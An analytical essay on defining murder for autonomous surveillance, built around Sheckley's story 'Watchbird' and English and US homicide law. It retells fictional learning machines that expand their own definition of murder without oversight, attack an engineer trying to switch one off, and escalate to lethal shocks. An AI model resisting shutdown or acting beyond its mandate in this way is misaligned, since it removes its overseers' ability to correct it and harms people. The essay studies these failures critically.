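# Defining murder for a machine: legal and moral concepts in autonomous surveillance

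## A fictional machine built to stop murder

Autonomous surveillance is the use of machines that watch people or places and raise an alarm, or act, without a human looking first. Examples include cameras that search for guns and software that scans chatbot conversations for threats. Every such system needs a rule that defines what it is looking for. A rule for detecting guns can rely mostly on shape, but a rule for murder is much harder to write. One person killing another can be a crime, an accident, self-defence or a soldier's duty, and the difference depends largely on facts that no sensor records.

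Robert Sheckley's short story *Watchbird*, published in the magazine Galaxy in February 1953, shows what can go wrong when engineers write the rule anyway. The full text has been free on Project Gutenberg since 2009 as *Watchbird by Robert Sheckley*. Sheckley (1928–2005) was an American satirist whose magazine stories of the 1950s are almost certainly still his best-known work, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Sheckley, Robert*. The same encyclopedia's entry on crime and punishment calls "Watchbird" a moral fable about a mechanical law-enforcer that tends to exceed its brief. That description fits the plot but is a little misleading about the fault, since for much of the story the machines stay within the brief the engineers wrote.

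A watchbird is a flying robot that finds people about to commit murder and knocks them down with an electric shock. In Sheckley's story, set in the future, criminologists have found that just before murderers kill, they give off an unusual brain wave and their glands behave oddly. Engineers first built a detector that was too big to move. They then tried a smaller one in police stations, but officers couldn't reach the scene in time, so the engineers gave the detector wings. Seven manufacturers win government contracts to supply the whole country, one region each.

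The detector misses some murderers because they don't show the signs. One of the manufacturers, Gelsen, has testified that watchbirds relying on it could stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders. The engineers therefore add learning circuits, which let each machine work out new ways to recognise murder and send them to all the others without anyone monitoring the exchange.

### The five conditions

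Gelsen's chief engineer, Macintyre, recites what is in the circuits:

1. The machine's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is "an act of violence" in which a living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of a living organism.
3. Most murderers show chemical and electrical changes that the machine can detect.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
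5. The machine can find them through data that fit the definition of murder in condition two.

Macintyre thinks this is foolproof, but the way the last condition uses the definition causes trouble. A watchbird hardly needs a definition of murder to catch a murderer who gives off the brain wave, because it can follow the signal. To catch anyone else, it has to search for whatever fits the wording of condition two, which is very broad. That wording doesn't mention persons, intention, or lawful reasons for killing, all of which a criminal court would ask about.

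### What the watchbirds stop

The watchbirds first stop Dinelli, a robber who panics when a grocer keeps walking towards his gun. One picks up the signal and stuns him as he is about to fire. Greco, a hired killer, is so used to the work that his body gives off no signal, but a watchbird detects him by extrapolating from data the others have sent it. It knocks him down twice, then kills him when he keeps trying to aim. Violent crime falls by half and then by half again, and Gelsen is ready to admit that his early doubts were wrong.

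Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and Gelsen responds that the meat packers should mechanise. Another gets into a prison during an execution and knocks down the warden and then a guard as each reaches for the switch. It throws a second guard against the wall when he draws his gun to shoot it, and keeps watch over the condemned man in the electric chair. A watchbird knocks down a farmer who raises his whip to a stubborn horse. Watchbirds stop a deer hunter, and hundreds of people telephone to complain, among them a fisherman whose family is starving. An old man stalking a fly with a rolled newspaper gets a mild shock, and his heart fails. A watchbird drives off a surgeon after the first incision, and the patient dies on the table. Finally, a tired driver called Jackson pulls over for a nap and reaches for his ignition key. The watchbird hits him twice because it treats the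 running engine as a functioning organism that he is about to stop.

By this time the watchbirds have classed themselves as living organisms too, so an engineer who tries to switch one off gets the same treatment. They also class the Earth as one and keep farmers from ploughing it. Cattle starve in their pens because no one can cut hay, and famine begins. The watchbirds do nothing about this because, Sheckley explains, starvation is an act of omission and they respond only to acts of commission.

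The government's remedy is the Hawk, a faster, armoured machine that also has learning circuits but no restrictions. The manufacturers rush it out to hunt watchbirds. In the last lines, a Hawk has discovered other kinds of living organism to kill.

### Gelsen and Macintyre

Gelsen objects to the learning circuits before the first mass-produced machine flies. At the meeting where the government gives its approval, he talks of "a moral danger in allowing a machine to make decisions that are rightfully Man's". A fellow manufacturer answers that the watchbird will only reinforce what honest men have always decided. The government's representative argues more persuasively that no other method can stop a murderer before he strikes, and that holding the machines back on philosophical grounds would be unfair to the innocent people killed every year. Gelsen has no answer and unhappily agrees.

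When he takes the worry to Macintyre, the engineer assumes he is afraid that machines will wake up and want to rule the world. Macintyre tells him that watchbirds have no more consciousness or volition than a car, a calculator or a thermometer. They receive a stimulus and carry out an operation. Nobody can bribe or drug them, and Macintyre thinks the best thing about them is that they are inhuman.

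Macintyre seems to be right about volition, at least within the story. Sheckley describes the watchbirds as lacking consciousness even at the height of the disaster, and the famine comes anyway. But Macintyre's comparison with a thermometer fails in other ways, because watchbirds knock people over and revise what they count as murder. Gelsen is closer to the danger but vague about where it lies. He worries about "machine thinking", but when Macintyre reads him the definition of murder, which covers butchers and surgeons, he decides that there can't be anything wrong.

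Once the complaints pile up, Macintyre concedes that they should have "qualified the conditions". Gelsen replies that they would first have to know "just why and what murder is", and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need the watchbirds. Macintyre disagrees, because he thinks they just need to tell the machines that some things that look like murder are not murder.

The first half of Gelsen's remark is hard to dispute. Someone has to decide which killings go on Macintyre's list of exceptions, and that person needs an understanding of murder that condition two doesn't provide. Whether a machine could apply such a list without a similar understanding is a separate question. The second half of the remark doesn't follow from the first. A judge who knew exactly what murder is still couldn't help when a man draws a gun in a dark alley, because knowing the definition doesn't provide the speed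 and presence that the watchbirds were meant to supply.

Two scientists had a version of this argument in the journal *Science* seven years later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines can produce things people haven't put into them, contrary to popular assumption. He cited draughts-playing programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He also warned that machines work so fast that human criticism may come long after it could do any good. If people can't interfere once the machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". He compared such machines to the magic in folk tales that grants a wish exactly as worded.

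Arthur Samuel, the computer scientist who wrote IBM's draughts program, replied that September that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the passage.

The two positions are less opposed than they sound when applied to "Watchbird". The machine's response to the slaughterman came from people, who wrote "living organism" when they meant "person". The result still surprised them, and Samuel's point about the will would have done little to reassure them.

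### Definitions, proxies and errors

Condition two is an attempt at an *operational definition*, one stated as conditions that a machine or an observer can check. The idea comes from the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to ask what measuring pressure meant in that range. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations", meaning the operations people use to measure it.

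Philosophers now mostly regard that as an extreme position, and the watchbirds help to show why. If murder were simply whatever met the machine's conditions, the machine could never be wrong about murder. In the ordinary, weaker use of the term, the conditions stand in for the concept and may represent it badly.

Bridgman's warnings have held up better than his theory of meaning. He noticed that people measure a football pitch with a ruler and the distance to the moon with light, yet call both results "length". He argued that concepts don't automatically extend beyond the domain in which they were first defined, and that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". Describing the victim as a "living organism" works while every case involves armed men in shops and streets, but the phrase also covers animals in a slaughterhouse.

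The brain wave is a *proxy*, an observable sign used in place of something that cannot be observed, here the intention to kill. Real governments have looked for such signs. EPIC (2011), an American privacy group, obtained documents on a Department of Homeland Security project called Future Attribute Screening Technology, which recorded heart rate, breathing and thermal activity to determine "malintent". According to EPIC, the agency had already run field tests and was considering conventions and sporting events as sites. The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* (2011) described the more modest aim of helping security officials test how well existing screening methods evaluate suspicious behaviour. A racing heart has many causes besides a plan to hurt someone. Sheckley's engineers have an easier task because, as far as the story goes, only murderers emit the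 signal their machine detects.

Even that signal misses people. Judged by the brain wave alone, Greco would be a *false negative*, a real instance of the concept that raises no alarm. The slaughterman is a *false positive*, an alarm for something that isn't an instance. The learning circuits remove the false negatives but add a great many false positives. Eventually false negatives return, because a watchbird guarding a parked car isn't watching an alley. By the end, a police captain reports that homicide has risen by 50 per cent.

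Both terms assume a standard outside the machine, so no one can count a system's errors before settling what the right answers are. Under condition two, the execution is a correct detection. A guard in the death chamber shouts that it isn't murder, and legally he is right, but some opponents of capital punishment would call it murder. Similarly, the cattle that starve in their pens are not murdered, but most people would call a jailer who deliberately starved a prisoner to death a murderer, and the watchbirds would not stop him.

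Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, base their advice on evaluating AI systems on this separation. Borrowing from the social sciences, they distinguish the loose everyday concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it and the resulting measurements. They argue that whether the definition reflects what people want is a conceptual debate, and whether the instrument captures the definition is an operational one. They warn that when nobody writes the definition out separately, the choices inside it can be found only by examining the instruments, which is very hard for people who aren't engineers. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) builds on the same idea and requires a written specification of the concept before any measuring.

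The manufacturers in Sheckley's story discuss the watchbirds' durability, recharging and learning circuits. The police captain, who has read about watchbirds in the Sunday supplements, talks about brain waves. Gelsen, who builds them, knows the circuits "only generally" and doesn't hear the definition of murder until the machines have been flying for a week.

### Three sources of error

The watchbirds' mistakes have different causes, and each cause needs its own repair.

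| What happens | Ordinary verdict | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Robber about to fire, stopped | Correct alarm | None |
| Hired killer, invisible to the original detector | False negative until the machines learn | Wrong proxy |
| Slaughterman, executioner, farmer and surgeon, stopped | False positives | Wrong definition |
| Jailer starving a prisoner, ignored (not a case in the story) | False negative | Wrong definition |
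| Driver turning off his engine, stopped | False positive | Changed definition |

Better sensors cannot fix a wrong definition; it has to be rewritten. A watchbird with perfect sight would still attack the surgeon, because an incision does break a living body, and the farmer, because condition two includes "maltreating". When the proxy is wrong, as with Greco, the definition may be fine but the sign fails to track it, and the remedy is a better sign or several of them. The driver's case is different because no reading of the original five conditions makes a car a living organism. The watchbirds first had to add themselves to that class and then reason that a car, being metal and running, belonged there too.

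Cattle are living organisms on the plainest reading of the words Macintyre recited, so the machines did not need to redefine murder to include slaughtering them. When the slaughterhouse report comes in, however, Gelsen blames the learning circuits, which he supposes have redefined the killing of animals as murder. A review on a University of Sydney site (2026) likewise traces the catastrophe to learning combined with literal-mindedness. Sheckley leaves the cause less clear, because he also writes that the machines kept extending their idea of an organism, so they may have added animals later.

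Judging by the conditions themselves, the more likely explanation is that the brain-wave proxy had been hiding the fault in the definition. While the machines relied mainly on the brain wave, they caught people like Dinelli, and a slaughterhouse worker doing his job presumably gives off no such signal. The excellent reports from the first week were evidence that the brain wave worked, but not that the definition did, because the machines had barely begun to use it.

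A changing definition also distorts the figures that might have revealed the change. As the watchbirds count more kinds of act as murder, the number of murders they record rises sharply. They take the rise as proof that mild shocks have failed and begin giving lethal ones.

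## Breaking murder into its legal elements

A designer who wanted something better than Macintyre's condition two could start with criminal law. Courts have distinguished murder from other killings for centuries, and lawyers divide the crime into *elements*, each of which a prosecutor must prove. These elements look a lot like a specification, because an act is murder if and only if all of them are present.

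In *Murder, she wrote*, Joshua Rozenberg notes that Parliament has never defined murder in a statute. England's definition comes from judges, who built on one that Sir Edward Coke wrote in the 17th century. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) uses an updated form of it. According to the CPS's *Homicide*, a person commits murder if they are of sound mind and, outside wartime, unlawfully kill a human being, intending to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm (really serious harm).

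The American federal murder statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 1111*, defines murder as "the unlawful killing of a human being with malice aforethought" and divides it into two degrees. The first degree covers premeditated killings, including those by poison or lying in wait, and killings during certain other crimes, such as robbery and arson. All other murders are second degree.

Most American murder trials, however, take place under state law. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code for state legislatures to borrow from. Its section 210.2 defines murder as causing another person's death purposely, knowingly, or with recklessness that shows extreme indifference to human life.

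| Element | England and Wales | US federal law | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human victim | Someone born alive and breathing through their own lungs | A human being | Someone who has been born and is alive |
| Death | Required | Required | Required |
| Causation | A substantial cause, though not necessarily the main one | The defendant's act must kill | Conduct without which the death would not have happened, with further limits |
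| Mens rea (state of mind) | Intention to kill or to cause really serious harm | Malice aforethought, plus premeditation for many first-degree murders | Purpose, knowledge or extreme recklessness |
| Unlawfulness | The word "unlawfully", and an exception for war | The word "unlawful" | No such word; separate sections list the justifications |

Even death, seemingly the easiest element, is hard for a machine to establish because it can come years after the attack. Coke's definition required the victim to die within a year and a day, but Parliament abolished that limit in 1996. Someone already convicted of assault can now be charged with murder if the victim dies of the injury years later. A machine that recorded the assault could not have correctly classified it as murder at the time, because the victim was still alive.

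If a machine succeeds in preventing a murder, there is no murder for it to detect. In Sheckley's story, a policeman notices this before any of the engineers do, and asks how the things watchbirds prevent can be crimes. Lawyers would answer that attempt is a separate crime with its own elements.

### Malice aforethought and serious injury

In England, at least, "malice aforethought" is the old name for the intention to kill or to cause really serious harm. The phrase is misleading because a murderer needs neither malice nor forethought. A man who kills his dying wife out of pity can have this intention, and so can a man who lashes out on impulse. The CPS tells prosecutors that intent is different from motive, and that they need not prove the killer wished for the result.

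American federal courts also count extreme recklessness about human life as malice, and they treat premeditation as an element separate from malice. The Ninth Circuit's *16.1 Murder—First Degree (18 U.S.C. § 1111)*, a model jury instruction, requires enough time for the killer to have been fully conscious of the intent and to have considered the killing. A designer would struggle to express this requirement as a number of seconds.

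Under current English law, an intention to cause serious harm is enough for murder if the victim dies. *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation by the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends law reforms for England and Wales, gives the example of an attacker who stabs someone in the hand, meaning to injure them seriously. If the victim dies, this is murder, even if the attacker never thought of death.

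Defenders of the rule usually argue that anyone who sets out to do really serious harm has chosen to endanger a life and cannot control whether the victim survives. The Law Commission partly agrees. It thinks the harm such attackers intend is close enough to death for their crime to still be called murder, but that they are usually less culpable than people who intend to kill. It also has evidence that the public associates the word "murderer" with an intention to kill.

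An attacker who means to kill and one who means to maim may look the same from above. The broad English definition of murder makes a machine's task somewhat easier because it doesn't require anyone to tell them apart. If the victim lives, however, the distinction matters, because attempted murder requires an intention to kill.

Someone would also have to decide what counts as serious. The Law Commission's *Homicide law* (2025), an earlier call for evidence, notes that in 2006 the commissioners declined to define the word and left it to the jury. The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth objected that it needed at least a partial definition, since the line between two degrees of murder would have depended on it. A court can manage without a definition because the jury considers the particular injury, but a watchbird's designer has to set the threshold before the machine flies.

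### Why "unlawful" is the hardest word

Unlike the other elements, which concern bodies and minds, "unlawful" refers to the rest of the law, so anyone who encodes it has to encode every rule that permits a killing.

The Chief Coroner, who issues guidance to coroners in England and Wales, takes "unlawfully" to mean not in self-defence, not in defence of another person and not by accident. This is a useful start, but it doesn't cover soldiers, executioners or doctors. The CPS handles soldiers through the old phrase "under the King's Peace", which excludes killing in war. Britain no longer has the death penalty, so English designers can ignore executioners, but American designers have to account for them because first-degree murder is punishable by death, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *1536. Murder*. When the guard in Sheckley's death chamber shouts that it isn't murder, he is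 relying on a court order made elsewhere, and a watchbird can't determine from the scene whether that order is valid.

Some exceptions are also hard to guess. In England, duress is no defence to murder, even for a man who kills a stranger because a gang has threatened to kill his child.

*Partial defences* leave the killing unlawful but reduce the verdict from murder to manslaughter. English law has three. Diminished responsibility covers killers whose recognised medical condition substantially impaired their judgment, understanding or self-control and explains what they did. Loss of control covers some people who feared serious violence or had an extremely grave grievance, provided that a person of the same age and sex with normal self-restraint might have reacted in a similar way. The third covers survivors of suicide pacts.

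Courts have rules for deciding a defence when the evidence is incomplete. Once there is enough evidence to raise self-defence or loss of control, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Defendants must prove diminished responsibility on the balance of probabilities, and they usually need an expert witness. A machine would need such defaults for nearly every case, since it has no witnesses to question and only a few seconds to act.

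### Anthony Bland and the two hands on the switch

Medical treatment produces some of the most difficult cases. Anthony Bland was 17 when his chest was crushed in the disaster at Hillsborough football ground on 15 April 1989. Lack of oxygen destroyed the higher functions of his brain. He could still breathe, but he was in a persistent vegetative state, unaware of anything, and a tube through his nose carried food to his stomach.

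By August his doctor, J. G. Howe, had concluded that Bland would never recover. Howe proposed to stop the feeding, and Bland would then die within about two weeks. A coroner warned Howe that he risked criminal proceedings, so the hospital trust, with the family's support, asked the courts to declare the plan lawful. The Official Solicitor, who represented Bland, argued that stopping the feeding would be murder.

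In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords found for the hospital, although on a simple reading of the elements there was a good case that stopping Bland's treatment would be murder. Bland was a living human being, the doctors knew that he would die if they stopped, and his death was the expected result of the plan. Lord Goff classed withdrawing treatment as an omission, even where a doctor has to take some physical step to do it, whereas giving the same patient a lethal injection would be murder. Such an omission is unlawful only if it breaches a duty to the patient, and he held that doctors have no duty to continue futile treatment.

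Lord Goff also imagined an intruder who maliciously switches off a life-support machine. He said the intruder may do "exactly the same act" as the doctor, but nobody could call it an omission, because the intruder is interfering with treatment that the doctor is giving. Better cameras would not help a watchbird distinguish the two, because it would need information about who each person was, what they owed the patient and whether the treatment still served a purpose.

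The British Medical Association had suggested safeguards that come closer to what a machine could check, such as waiting 12 months before confirming the diagnosis and having two other independent doctors agree. These would help to show that treatment is futile, but they don't define "futile".

The elements are also less separate than they look in the table above. A doctor may lawfully give a dying patient painkillers that will shorten the patient's life. Lord Goff said that when the treatment is lawful, the law regards the illness or injury as the only cause of death. Whether the treatment was lawful therefore determines whether it counts as a cause, although an engineer would expect to test for causation first.

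### The conjoined twins

The Court of Appeal's *In re A (Children) (Conjoined Twins)* (2001) concerned baby girls joined at the pelvis, whom the judges called Jodie and Mary. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, and she depended on blood that Jodie's heart pumped through a shared artery. Doctors expected the strain to kill both girls within three to six months, or perhaps a little longer. If surgeons separated them, Jodie would probably have a fairly normal life and Mary would die within minutes. The parents, devout Roman Catholics, refused to consent.

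The first judge to hear the case allowed the operation by analogy with *Bland*, reasoning that the surgeons would only be withdrawing Mary's blood supply. The three appeal judges disagreed, since cutting an artery is plainly an act. They allowed the operation all the same, in September 2000, but for different reasons:

- Lord Justice Ward held that the doctors owed conflicting duties to the two girls and could choose the lesser evil. He also compared the surgeons to people defending Jodie from a fatal threat.
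- Lord Justice Brooke relied on necessity.
- Lord Justice Robert Walker reasoned that the surgeons' purpose was to save Jodie, so they had no murderous intention towards Mary.

The Australian judge Michael Kirby, in *Siamese Twins Case Presents Serious Legal Doubts*, wrote that the judges' reasons "could not have been more different", and he found none of them wholly satisfying. He objected that defending another person usually means acting in an emergency, whereas this operation was planned and the "assailant" was an innocent baby. Necessity was not an easy answer either, because the common law had resisted that defence for more than a century.

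The missing element was unlawfulness for Ward and Brooke, and at least partly mens rea for Walker. A designer who knew only the outcome could write two different rules that fit it, and those rules would give different results in the next case.

Ward tried to limit the precedent to cases where nobody can save X without causing Y's death, where Y's continued existence will inevitably kill X within a short time, and where X can live independently but Y never could. This is probably about as checkable a rule as a judge could give for such a case. Even so, Robert Wheeler (2019), in *Separating conjoined twins*, doubted that surgeons could still rely on the judgment.

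In another of Ward's examples, which is more relevant to watchbirds than the twins are, a six-year-old boy is shooting everyone in sight in a school playground. He is too young to be acting unlawfully, but the law would fully justify killing him to protect the others. A machine that followed the legal definition of murder exactly would not stop him.

A serious objection to copying the legal definition of murder is that it mainly serves to settle whom to convict and of what, whereas a watchbird is there to keep people alive. Diminished responsibility matters a great deal at a trial, but it is no reason to let a killing go ahead. The law on defending other people is probably a better starting point for a preventive machine, because it deals directly with when someone may stop an attacker.

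### Different laws, different murders

The designer also has to choose which country's law to apply. Suppose no machine arrives to stop Dinelli, the robber in "Watchbird". The grocer threatens to break every bone in his body and keeps coming, and Dinelli panics and fatally shoots him. To convict Dinelli of murder, an English prosecutor would have to prove that he meant to kill or seriously injure the grocer. His lawyer might argue loss of control because he feared serious violence, but a jury would probably have little sympathy for that defence from an armed robber.

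If the federal statute applied, none of this would matter much, because it makes a killing during a robbery first-degree murder. Lawyers call this *felony murder*. The intention to commit the other crime replaces the intention to kill, so the rule can cover an accidental shot. Parliament abolished the English version in 1957, and an English prosecutor would normally treat such a shot as manslaughter. Under the Model Penal Code, taking part in a robbery only creates a presumption of extreme recklessness.

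Jurisdictions also differ on who can be a murder victim. In England, the victim must have been born alive, but California's murder statute has covered the killing of a fetus since 1970, with exceptions that include lawful abortion. Countries also differ on assisted dying. Lord Goff said that an English doctor who gives a lethal drug to end a patient's suffering commits murder, and that only legislation could change this. In the Netherlands, a doctor who does the same thing under the conditions of a 2002 law commits no crime, so a watchbird would need a different definition of murder in each country.

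### The Law Commission's review

English law may also change while the designer is still working from it. In 2006 the Law Commission called the law of homicide a "rickety structure set upon shaky foundations" and recommended splitting murder into two degrees. The government decided that the time was not right. In December 2024 the Ministry of Justice asked the commissioners to look again, and in June 2026 they published new provisional proposals:

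| Proposed verdict | What it would cover | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | Killing with intent to kill | Mandatory life |
| Second-degree murder | Killing with intent to cause serious injury | Up to life |
| Murder with a partial defence | Killing with intent to kill, where a partial defence succeeds | Up to life |
| Manslaughter | Killing by recklessness, gross negligence or a dangerous crime | Up to life |

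The English proposal and the American federal statute define first-degree murder differently. Someone who kills intentionally but on a sudden impulse would be guilty of first-degree murder under the English proposal. Under the federal statute, the same killing would usually be second-degree murder because it was not premeditated.

For a designer, the biggest change would be to the partial defences. Someone who kills intentionally with diminished responsibility is now convicted of manslaughter, not murder. Under the proposals, the killing would be a kind of murder. A machine whose definition followed the verdicts would have to reclassify all such killings as murder, even though the killings themselves would be no different.

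The consultation closed on 30 September 2026, and the commissioners are now analysing the responses, according to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide*. They plan to publish proposals on defences and sentencing in summer 2027 and a final report in 2028, after which the government will decide what to do. They have therefore not yet made detailed proposals on self-defence and the other full defences, which a designer would need to encode "unlawful". The review excludes offences of harming a fetus and will cover assisted dying only as far as needed to keep homicide law coherent.

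### Lawful killings that people call murder

In the twins' case, Ward said, "This court is a court of law, not of morals." The judges in *Bland* were uncomfortable about the gap between law and morals. Lord Browne-Wilkinson admitted that his conclusion would strike some people as "almost irrational", since it allowed a slow death from lack of food but forbade a quick one by injection. He found it difficult to give a moral answer to that, but had no doubt that it was the law. Lord Mustill saw no relevant ethical difference between the two courses. The Archbishop of Westminster, in his submission to the Court of Appeal in the twins' case, said that aiming to end an innocent life is just as wrong by omission as by an act.

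Critics can therefore consider a lawful act, such as an execution, to be murder. Some vegetarians also use the word for the killing in slaughterhouses, which would count as murder under the watchbirds' definition too.

English law also treats as murder some killings that many people would hesitate to call murder. Mercy killing is one example, and the CPS has prosecutors weigh a list of public-interest factors before they bring such a case. Before 1922, a mother convicted of murdering her newborn baby faced a mandatory death sentence. Juries became increasingly reluctant to convict, and Parliament created the separate offence of infanticide.

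For a machine that the state operates, the legal concept of murder is probably a better choice than the moral one. People can look the law up, argue about it in court and vote to change it. Engineers who encoded a moral concept would have to take sides on abortion, euthanasia and meat without having been elected to do so. But a machine that applies the law perfectly can still protect a killing that many people consider murder.

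### Ten acts

The table below applies Macintyre's condition two, in its original wording, to ten acts. The correct answers follow English law, except for the execution, which follows American federal law. Each row assumes that nobody intervenes, so both gunmen fire and their victims die. The poisoning, the starving child and the killing in self-defence are not from Sheckley's story.

| Act | Condition two | Law | Error | Element missing from condition two |
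|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughtering an animal | Murder | Not murder | False positive | Human victim |
| Carrying out an execution | Murder | Not murder | False positive | Unlawfulness |
| Performing surgery | Murder | Not murder | False positive | Death, or unlawfulness if the patient dies |
| Whipping a horse | Murder | Not murder | False positive | Human victim and death |
| Turning off an engine | Not murder, until the machines class cars as organisms | Not murder | None, then false positive | Human victim |
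| Robber shooting a grocer | Murder | Murder, if he means to kill or seriously injure | None | None |
| Hired killer shooting his target | Murder | Murder | None | None |
| Slow poisoning | Doubtful | Murder | False negative, if "violence" means force | Causation by any means |
| Deliberately starving one's own child | Not murder | Murder, if the parent means to kill or seriously harm | False negative | Causation by omission |
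| Killing in reasonable self-defence | Murder | Not murder | False positive | Unlawfulness |

Condition two clearly gets six of the ten cases wrong, with five false positives and one false negative. Poisoning is a seventh error if "violence" has its usual meaning. The definition opens with "an act of violence" and later mentions "otherwise stopping the functions" of an organism, and stirring arsenic into a cup of tea fits the later words much better than the opening ones. The engine case becomes an eighth error once the machines have extended their idea of an organism.

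To cover the starving child, the definition of murder must include omissions and specify who has a duty to act. LexisNexis' *Offences against the person and property* confirms that murder can be by "act or omission", and in 1918 an English court upheld the murder convictions of a father and his partner who had starved his seven-year-old daughter. But England has no general duty to rescue, so a stranger who fails to feed a hungry child is not a murderer. If the engineers added omissions to the definition without adding duties, the watchbirds could treat anyone who had walked past a beggar as a suspect.

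Some repairs are easy. Changing the victim from a "living organism" to a "human being" excludes the slaughterhouse, the horse and the engine, and requiring a death excludes ordinary surgery. The definition would still cover the execution, the killing in self-defence and the operation that goes wrong, because excluding them depends on the word "unlawful".

None of the errors on the list depends on mens rea alone, because nobody on it kills purely by accident. A careful driver who hits a child running into the road would produce such an error, since the collision certainly breaks a living organism but the driver lacks mens rea. The brain wave gave Sheckley's engineers a rough test for a killer's state of mind, but condition two doesn't include one.

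## Whether murder can be put into rules at all

Macintyre's remedy for the watchbirds is a list of exceptions. The legal elements of murder would help him find the exceptions he forgot, but they don't guarantee that the list will ever be complete. Philosophers of language, law and ethics have argued that any finished set of conditions will eventually get a case wrong or leave it undecided. If they are right, more careful engineers would also have failed, though it would have taken longer.

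### Radioactive gold and exploding goldfinches

Friedrich Waismann, a Viennese philosopher who drew heavily on Ludwig Wittgenstein, introduced the idea of *open texture* in 1945. He distinguished it from vagueness in a summary that Shapiro and Roberts quote: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." "Heap" is vague because people hesitate over small heaps, and they could fix this by agreeing on a number of grains. "Gold" isn't vague in that way, since chemists have good tests for it. But suppose a lump of metal passed every test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Nobody has decided whether to call that gold, because nobody expected such a case.

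The philosopher J. L. Austin imagined a goldfinch that meets every known criterion for being one and then explodes. As Margalit explains in *Open Texture*, Waismann thought that no set of rules could determine how to apply terms like "goldfinch" in all possible situations, because people cannot foresee them all.

The legal definition of murder has both problems. "Really serious harm" is vague, and Parliament could make it more precise with a schedule of injuries. "Alive" has open texture. When Coke wrote his definition, nobody had to ask whether a person with a beating heart was alive, and he could not have anticipated the question however careful he was. In the 20th century, ventilators began to keep hearts beating after the brain stem had died, and doctors and judges had to decide whether such patients were already dead. English courts now accept that they are.

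The watchbirds themselves are another unforeseen case, since Sheckley's engineers wrote "living organism" without considering their own product.

Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. Perhaps the radioactive lump already is or isn't gold, and chemists only have to find out which. This objection is less helpful for murder, because no experiment could have settled whether a patient on a ventilator was dead in the sense that matters for homicide, so judges had to choose.

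Open texture means that nobody can guarantee a definition will work in every future case, but the definition may still fail only rarely. Jewellers have traded gold for centuries without finding a sample that emits a new kind of radiation. A designer does have to add a default for cases unlike any that the engineers considered. Judges faced with a ventilator could adjourn and hear arguments, but the watchbirds extended their own definition and acted on it immediately.

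### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart of Oxford and Lon Fuller of Harvard argued about rules in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Ordinary cars are in what he called the *core* of the rule, where it plainly applies. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in the *penumbra*, where the wording doesn't settle the matter and a judge has to decide what the law ought to be. Hart was answering the legal realists, who thought rules settle very little. He suspected they had spent too much time on the difficult cases that reach appeal courts.

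Fuller replied that even the core depends on what a rule is for. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, but it is not clear that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller also imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to stop people from living there. A tired passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train breaks this rule, but someone who has moved in with all his furniture and happens to be awake does not.

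Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the sleeping passenger a better example than the truck. Someone could argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger is asleep by any standard. Schauer also thinks Fuller's examples undermine part of Fuller's own theory. The truck is a puzzle only because everyone knows what "vehicle" means before they ask about the rule's purpose. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies instead, no one would have asked whether the rule applied. So a rule's wording can give a clear answer that is also a bad one.

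Most of the watchbirds' early mistakes, such as stopping the slaughterman and the surgeon, are like this. Schauer mentions an example from the 17th-century jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, in which a surgeon performs an emergency operation in the street and so violates a ban on drawing blood there. A sensible constable would realise that the lawmakers had brawlers in mind. Macintyre admits that the engineers were counting on the watchbirds to show the same good sense: "We figured the watchbirds would think as we do."

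One response to Fuller is to give the machine the purpose of the rule as well as its wording. Sheckley's engineers did this in a way, since their first condition is a purpose. But that purpose is to stop murder, so the machine still needs the faulty definition to apply it. With a more informative purpose, such as keeping people alive, a watchbird would leave the slaughterman and the farmer alone. It would still intervene in the execution, though, and the new purpose might lead it to confiscate cigarettes.

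Hart later conceded that a rule's purpose could help determine its core. He had also claimed in 1961 that legal rules always carry an open "unless", with exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Such a rule is *defeasible*, meaning that it holds unless an exception applies, and logicians can write such rules formally. Schauer thinks Hart was wrong to treat all legal rules as defeasible in this way. Judges can add exceptions to rules that earlier judges made, but a legal system can also forbid its officials to do so.

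### Why anyone would keep a bad rule

A rule that covers more than its purpose requires is over-inclusive, and it will sometimes produce bad results. Schauer regards those results as the trade-off for not letting judges, bureaucrats and police officers modify a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. Such rules are also predictable. For example, a visitor who reads a sign banning vehicles from a park can leave a truck at home without having to work out the purpose of the ban.

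This defence has some force for machines. Most people would trust a judge more than a watchbird to decide when following a law's wording would defeat its purpose, which is a reason to make the watchbird follow the wording. Predictable machines would also let people plan. In Sheckley's story, people quickly learn what the watchbirds react to and stop doing it.

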